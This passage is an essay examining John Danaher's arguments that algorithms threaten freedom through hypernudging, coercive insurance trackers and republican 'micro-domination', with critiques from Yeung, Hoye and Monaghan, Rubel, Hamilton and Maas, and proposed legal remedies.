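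She can still refuse, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who developed the theory of nudging, defend ordinary nudges partly for that reason. They add that no arrangement of options is neutral, since somebody has to decide what happens to employees who do nothing. Critics reply that the designers of an opt-out pension hope people won't exercise their choice. Yeung mentions two further criticisms, that the designers may have bad motives and that nudges usually work best when nobody notices them. Both apply more strongly to the shopping app. Employees can read the rules of their pension scheme and discuss them with one another, but the customer can't learn much from talking to a friend, because the app sends the friend different messages.

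Danaher has given different accounts of how new hypernudging is. In 2018 he wrote that it differs from nudging only in degree, and that the difference tends toward personalisation rather than outright manipulation, though he thought regulators would have to deal with the risk of abuse. In 2019 he called it a distinctively algorithmic mechanism that older technology could not have provided. The two statements are compatible if the difference in degree is large enough, which depends on how much personalising and updating a nudge adds to its effect.

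Danaher describes what the technology makes possible, but he cites no experiment that measures what personalisation and continual updating add. A suitable experiment would have one system try to persuade two groups of people, with personal data about only one of them. Any gap between the groups would show the effect of personalisation. A third group, for whom the system kept adjusting its approach over several weeks, would show what updating adds. If both effects were small, machines might still be persuasive, but hypernudging would not be a special danger. Danaher says that it is easy to overstate how personal these tools are, because most of them generalise from very large pooled datasets.

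### Have people seen it all before?

A sceptic can say that parents, priests, politicians and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and that algorithms are just their latest tool. Danaher takes this objection seriously because people often scrutinise the risks of a new technology while ignoring those of existing arrangements. An app may even free its user from an older influence, as when a record of her habits makes her question a routine she learned from her family. In the 2019 paper, Danaher replies that a difference between algorithms and older influences matters only if it changes the effects on people and not just the methods, and he considers three possible differences of this kind.

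Danaher is most convinced by the argument that algorithms threaten freedom through their speed and scale. People have learned to notice when another person is pressuring them, and they usually have time to resist. A system that operates across much of daily life and changes its approach faster than they can follow may overwhelm those defences.

Danaher is less worried about the concentration of power in a few technology companies. The Catholic Church once shaped many Europeans' choices from morning to night, throughout their lives, and he thinks a typical European today has more varied options and faces more fragmented power. In the 2018 paper, he added that concentration has an advantage, because it is easier to hold a few well-known firms to account. His example is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to influence voters. The comparison with the Church answers the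 claim that concentrated power is new, but not the complaint that it is harmful. Europeans spent centuries limiting the Church's power, and few of them would accept a company's power just because the Church once had more.

Danaher is undecided about personalisation. A tool that adapts to its user may help her act on preferences she endorses on reflection, such as reading more novels, but it may also adapt to her impulses and keep her watching short videos. Personalisation could also weaken collective resistance, because people who are each influenced differently do not see themselves as victims of the same influence.

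Danaher concludes that the threat algorithms pose to freedom may differ from earlier threats, mainly because of their speed and scale. But rapid updating overwhelms people's defences only if the updated messages change what people do, and this argument, like the one about hypernudging, lacks a measurement of that effect.

### An insurer's driving tracker

Some car insurers offer better deals to drivers who let a device or an app monitor how they drive. At first this only adds an option, but Danaher thinks insurance markets could turn the offer into a threat. Imagine four drivers whose accidents cost an insurer an average of £200, £400, £600 and £800 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so, leaving profit aside, it charges each £500. It then offers drivers who accept a tracker a price equal to their own expected cost. The two safest drivers accept. The other two cost £700 on average,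 so the price without a tracker rises to £700, and the third driver gives in as well. She used to pay £500 and nobody monitored her. Now she can pay £600 with a tracker or at least £700 without one, and both are worse than what she had.

Danaher defines coercion as a threat to make someone worse off than some existing baseline, so whether the insurer has coerced her depends on the baseline chosen. She is worse off than she was last year, but the two safest drivers were subsidising her then, and she now pays what her own driving costs.

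The tracker filters few choices and provides little slack, since it gives a driver one more thing to think about. It could make her more rational by showing her that she brakes too late. It could also produce an unexplained score that she tries to raise, perhaps by avoiding a hard stop she ought to make. The risk of manipulation depends on the design. Yeung classifies regulatory algorithms into eight types by whether they are fixed or adaptive, whether they react to violations or predict them, and whether they recommend penalties or impose them automatically. A tracker that applies fixed rules to recorded speeding and leaves the penalty to a person threatens freedom less than one that predicts bad driving and raises the premium automatically. It also matters what the tracker replaces, since an insurer without tracking data may charge a careful nineteen-year-old for the accidents of other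 nineteen-year-olds.

Judging case by case can therefore distinguish a better tracker from a worse one. It doesn't show how to weigh the young driver's gain against the third driver's loss, because Danaher doesn't weight the mechanisms. He advises individuals to accept help with goals that are important and hard to reach alone, to think twice about the rest, and to remember that they have the power to refuse. But the third driver's power to refuse shrank because of what other people accepted. Anyone who judged the contracts one at a time would have approved the first two, which left both drivers better off, and missed their effect on her.

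In insurance, then, the whole market needs to be judged, and a regulator can do that better than a driver can. Danaher suggests that the law might ban or limit the more coercive uses of algorithms in insurance. One such limit would be a cap on how much more insurers may charge for cover without a tracker. The third driver would keep a real choice, and the safest drivers would pay for part of it through higher premiums.

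## Can many small algorithmic controls add up to domination?

Danaher's fifth mechanism, micro-domination, covers controls too small for most people to complain about. The driver who gave in to her insurer's tracker, by contrast, lost a noticeable sum of money. Danaher claims that someone who lives under enough of these small controls can be dominated, in the republican sense of depending on another's goodwill, even if each one is trivial. The claim combines an argument about mass surveillance with an idea from disability studies.

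### From surveillance to small controls

The argument about surveillance comes from Hoye and Monaghan (2015), in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*. They were dissatisfied with the usual ways of criticising it. Marxists treat surveillance as control from above, and liberals ask whether the state has intruded on someone's privacy without consent. Both concentrate on the state, so they have less to say about companies whose users have clicked "agree". Followers of Michel Foucault do notice private power, and notice that people help to police themselves, but they tend to avoid the question of freedom. Hoye and Monaghan thought republicans could answer it. In his 2017 post for the IEET, Danaher put their case in three steps:

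1. Freedom as non-domination requires the robust absence of arbitrary interference across the core areas of a person's life.
2. Algocratic governance, at least where it relies on mass surveillance, makes arbitrary interference possible in some of those areas.
3. Therefore algocratic governance makes people less free.

Danaher extends the argument from surveillance to algocracy because most algocratic systems rely on data about people, and people worry about surveillance mainly because of what somebody might do with the data. He writes that there would be little to debate if all the data went to a distant galaxy and nobody ever used it.

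Danaher admits that premise 2 needs more examples. It also needs more than the mere possibility of interference. A hospital could misuse its patients' records, but if the law would punish it for doing so, its power over the patients is not arbitrary. The premise may therefore be true of one system and false of another, depending on who oversees the people holding the data.

The idea that small controls can add up comes from Tom O'Shea's *Disability and Domination*, which studies the power that institutions have over people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities. Someone who relies on carers may need their goodwill to get up, use the toilet, eat or go outside. No court would hear a case about one postponed walk, but if the carers can say "not now" to everything, every day, that person has very little freedom. O'Shea called this micro-domination. Orlando Lazar's *Micro-domination*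 (2021) finds the same pattern in ordinary tenancies and jobs, where a landlord can tell a tenant to cut the grass every week, or a manager can tell an employee to wear trousers instead of jeans.

Danaher applied the idea to algorithms in a blog post, *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018), and gave it a two-part definition. Micro-domination consists of many small, seemingly trivial instances of domination, where:

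- (a) each instance is real domination, meaning that the person is subject to someone else's arbitrary will and may face intervention if she steps out of line;
- (b) the instances together are a significant threat to her freedom.

Condition (a) keeps the idea from covering every nuisance. Someone who gets fifty unwanted emails a day has reason to be annoyed, but she isn't dominated unless the senders have some power over her.

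### Testing Danaher's own day

Danaher's examples come from a day in his own life. A sleep monitor woke him at the time it calculated was best. His social media feed showed him posts chosen for his interests and prompted him to write something, because his 1,000 followers hadn't heard from him in a while. A fitness app reminded him to go for a run, and Google Maps planned his drive to a meeting. He concludes that we are now the subjects of many "algorithmic masters", but he does not check each device against condition (a). To do that, we need to know who could interfere and what happens to a user who ignores the device.

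| Device | Who could interfere, and how | What happens if he ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep alarm | The app's maker could change or withdraw the alarm | He sleeps late |
| Exercise reminder | The app's maker could change or withdraw the reminders | He gets more reminders, and perhaps misses a badge |
| Map route | Google could change which route it highlights | The app plots a new route |
| Social feed | The platform could change what he sees, hide his posts or close his account | He may reach fewer people |

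The alarm, the reminder and the map seem to fail the test, because their makers have power over the tools but little over the choices the tools help with. The fitness company can send Danaher a hundred reminders or none, but it cannot make him run or stop him from running. Republicans count power even when it goes unused, but the company doesn't have this power at all.

The social feed is a better example, because the platform controls how he reaches those 1,000 people. How serious that control is depends on what he uses the feed for. A potter who finds most of her customers there has far more to fear from a closed account than someone who posts holiday photographs.

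The other devices could pass the test if somebody else, such as an employer, backed them with a threat. A courier can't ignore the map if her employer fines her for detours, and an office worker can't ignore the exercise reminder if his employer ties his bonus to his step count.

Condition (b) raises a separate difficulty. A care home resident depends on the same few people for everything. If she complains about breakfast, they can make her wait for her walk, so she has to keep them happy all day. Danaher's devices, by contrast, may come from several companies, and a quarrel with one need not affect how the others treat him. Small powers add up much faster when one body holds them all, or when the holders share what they know. A personal agent that plans its user's journeys, buys her groceries and answers her email would bring that user closer to the resident's position, because one company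 would have some control over all three.

### Hiding a pregnancy from marketers

Danaher's main evidence that people who step out of line meet resistance is the experience of Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who in 2014 described trying to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. By her account, a pregnant woman's marketing data was worth about $1.50, compared with about 10 cents for an average person's. She avoided using credit cards for anything to do with the baby and asked her family and friends not to mention the pregnancy on social media. When an uncle sent her a private message about it on Facebook, she deleted his messages and unfriended him. She also browsed with Tor, software that hides a user's identity. When her husband went to a corner shop to buy enough gift cards to pay for a stroller on Amazon, a sign behind the cashier warned that the shop could limit purchases of prepaid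 cards and had to report excessive ones to the authorities.

Danaher writes that Vertesi's behaviour ended up "being flagged as potentially criminal", and he repeats this in his 2019 paper. The passage he quotes supports a weaker claim. Vertesi mentions the sign and says that her precautions, taken together, looked like illicit activity, but she doesn't say that anyone reported or questioned her. The sign was also about a duty to inform the authorities, and had nothing to do with the marketers she was avoiding. Her story therefore has no one like Torvald, who could punish Nora for defying him. It does show how burdensome it can be to avoid being tracked, even for an expert.

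One case can't show how often this happens. Danaher accepts that he would need many more, though he suspects that Vertesi's experience is typical. He adds that he would be extremely doubtful of a candidate for an academic job who had no considerable online presence. This may be better evidence than Vertesi's pregnancy, because Danaher is describing how he would use his own power over someone's career. But people who make hiring decisions would have that power without any algorithm.

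### Who is the master?

One objection is that algorithms are only tools, and the real masters are companies such as Facebook and the people who run them. Danaher partly agrees, but replies that tools still matter because they make the domination possible and determine how far it reaches. If the objection is right, his phrase "algorithmic masters" is misleading, but the companies still dominate their users.

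Sparks and Jayaram, as summarised in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), go further and suggest that government by algorithm could reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and doesn't get hungry or proud. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, they add, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, or the program may carry out the will of its creators. This condition is important because automation can move arbitrary power from a clerk, who could turn down a customer he disliked, to whoever sets the program's criteria, who can turn down thousands of people at once.

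Hoye and Monaghan call the power of surveillance "functionally agentless", because so many overlapping and secretive bodies take part in it that no individual makes much difference. This poses a harder problem for republicans, who usually say that only agents can dominate. Bad weather, for example, restricts what people can do but doesn't dominate them. Hoye and Monaghan conclude that republicans should account for power without an agent.

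Danaher was not convinced in 2017. He pointed out that Pettit allows groups to be agents, and that algocratic systems might meet some of the conditions for agency too. He also wondered how useful it would be to call a system dominating if nobody could control how it works. A year later he wrote that he had no problem extending the concept of domination to cases without human masters, although "conceptual purists" might.

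His earlier caution seems wiser. The slave's complaint is that he lives at another person's mercy, and a system that belongs to no one does not put anyone in that position. We can also easily give up looking for an agent too soon. A lender might turn someone down because of a score compiled from a dozen databases. Perhaps nobody intended that result, but the lender chose to rely on the score and could stop. A republican can hold the lender to account without tracing all the data behind the score.

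### Consent, leaving and the price of convenience

Users can delete these services, but their agreement to the terms is often weak evidence that they are not dominated. Rubel and colleagues cite research finding that only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers open the contract. In a 2014 experiment by Europol, six people accepted terms for free Wi-Fi that required them to hand over their first-born child for eternity. Even a careful reader agrees only to the app as it is that day, and, as Danaher points out, the companies keep monitoring and updating these tools after people start to rely on them.

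The freedom to leave is a better safeguard than consent, because a company that is easy to leave has to treat its users reasonably well. Hamilton gives two reasons why this freedom is not enough. Some services are so widespread that avoiding them would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even for work. And people who leave social media are still governed by the politicians its users elect. The second reason is too broad, since it would also apply to newspapers and television, which influence elections too. Hamilton accepts this and says that older media may also threaten republican freedom.

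The first reason is sound, but it doesn't apply to every tool. Anyone can replace a sleep alarm in a minute, but an email account that holds ten years of a person's work is much harder to replace. In 2019, Danaher put more weight on the freedom to leave, reminding people of their power to refuse. He admitted in a footnote that some of his earlier work had tended to treat users as helpless.

One could also accept that these controls exist but say the convenience is worth it. Danaher compares this with the dispute about micro-aggressions, which are small everyday slights against members of minorities. Critics of that idea say it makes people oversensitive and threatens free speech. Oversensitivity to algorithms would presumably threaten efficiency and productivity, and Danaher says he does not know whether the loss of freedom outweighs those gains. A reader of his post commented that a 14-year-old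 son would feel micro-dominated whenever his parents told him to brush his teeth.

The comparison with a price assumes that people must give up the service to escape the domination, but often they don't have to. If the law required a platform to give a reason and allow an appeal whenever it closed an account, the potter would be less at its mercy and could still sell her pots there. The objection is stronger when a check would be slow or expensive, and a check on an alarm clock probably isn't worth having.

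### Other accounts of what is wrong

Rubel and colleagues offer one of several rivals to Danaher's diagnosis. They require autonomy as well as non-domination, and call the combined ideal "ecological non-domination". It includes the quality of a person's agency, or how well she can form and act on her own values. They apply the ideal to Uber, whose app by default reminds drivers of their goals and lines up the next passenger before the current ride ends. They find this harmless because a driver may well want it, but they object to the uncertain bonuses. Drivers who accept a ride at a raised "surge" price don't know whether they will be paid at that rate, and a tiered scheme rewards those who complete enough rides in a week. One driver recalled doing 94 rides in about three days to reach the platinum tier.

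This explains what is wrong with the bonuses better than Danaher's account does, since part of the harm is that drivers push themselves to exhaustion. But Rubel and colleagues' verdict on the default settings shows why domination matters too. They call the settings harmless as long as Uber does not covertly reset them, but a republican would want to know what stops Uber from doing that.

Structural critics of targeted advertising think it is a mistake to concentrate on individuals, as Danaher does when he adds up many small controls over one person. They add up small effects on many people instead. An advert that changes one vote in a thousand barely affects anyone who sees it, but it could decide a close election, so whoever can place it has great power. These critics also doubt that individual consent can solve the problem, because a model trained on people who share their data can make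 good predictions about people who don't.

Radical republicans, who think that economic and social structures can dominate people, point out that a worker may be free to leave any particular employer and still have to work for some employer. Similarly, someone may be able to give up any one platform but not all of them. This helps Danaher with the problem of separate companies, since a user can be trapped even if the companies never cooperate. Danaher has some sympathy for one radical republican, Michael Thompson, but in 2018 he kept to the narrower view of Pettit and Quentin Skinner. The radical view would bring back the difficulty of explaining domination without a master.

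Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, turns from platforms to the software that hospitals, courts and welfare offices use. A Dutch childcare benefits system, for example, was likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as a higher fraud risk. Maas, who is Dutch and has no children, asks whether such a system dominates people who might have to deal with it one day. Maas argues that domination is not limited to marginalised groups, because new technology can upset anybody's life, as ChatGPT did for teachers and scriptwriters. Maas blames an economic order that lets companies release inventions before anyone has regulated them, and concludes that everyone in a digital society is dominated by potential successful innovators.

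That conclusion is too broad. Pettit's reply to Kolodny applies here, because a company that might invent something powerful does not have that power yet, so for now there is only a risk of domination. Maas is more persuasive in limiting the concern to the basic liberties, as Pettit does. Losing childcare benefits can threaten those liberties by itself. This suggests that a welfare office is a better place to look for domination by algorithm than the morning Danaher describes.

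### What could be done

In his 2019 paper, Danaher advises individuals to choose their tools carefully and considers what markets and the law could do. A company might advertise its respect for autonomy, as Apple does for privacy, but he expects little from markets because companies that depend on advertising need to capture people's attention. He suggests that the law could break up the largest firms, favour tools that follow stated preferences over those that predict them, and perhaps ban tools that adapt too fast for people to resist, much as subliminal advertising was banned. He also discusses two possible new rights. Frischmann and Selinger's "right to be off" would let people live without having algorithmic tools imposed on them, and Danaher's own "right to attentional protection" would limit how companies capture attention.

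The right to be off would have helped Vertesi, and limits on speed target hypernudging. But these proposals do little for people who want to keep using a service and have some say in how it treats them. Breaking up a company would make it easier to leave, but each smaller company could still change its app at will.

Republicans concentrate on this kind of control. Hamilton borrows Pettit's idea of "antipower", the power that weaker people can use to hold stronger ones to account. Hamilton's examples include the "Not Interested" button on social media and Apple's option to ask apps not to track their users. These are useful, but a button that the company can remove next month is rather like Torvald's permission, and it becomes a real check only if the company has to keep it. Hamilton also wants citizens to be able to contest automated decisions, and international institutions to deal with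 companies that operate across borders.

Hoye and Monaghan propose an antipower dedicated to surveillance and stronger protection of privacy. They warn against the common republican safeguard of having rival institutions watch one another. Because surveillance cuts across institutions, they think more watchers would mean more domination. Danaher tends to agree, but notes that supporters of sousveillance believe the opposite.

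A right to complain works badly for small controls because, according to *Micro-domination*, it relies on victims who object strongly enough to use it, and people may not do that over choices that seem unimportant to them. O'Shea also sees limits to contestation, and in *Disability and Domination* he proposes a participatory alternative that he thinks would better serve people with mental disorders and cognitive disabilities. Maas wants the law to make participation compulsory, because developers can otherwise ignore whomever they like. The EU's AI Act, for instance, says only that organisations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders". Maas suggests that every design process should include an independent party who advises on whom to consult and checks that developers take the answers into account.

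Food safety inspectors visit restaurant kitchens without waiting for a customer to fall ill. Regulators could examine everyday apps' default settings and rules for closing accounts in the same way, and order changes even if no user had thought the matter worth a complaint.
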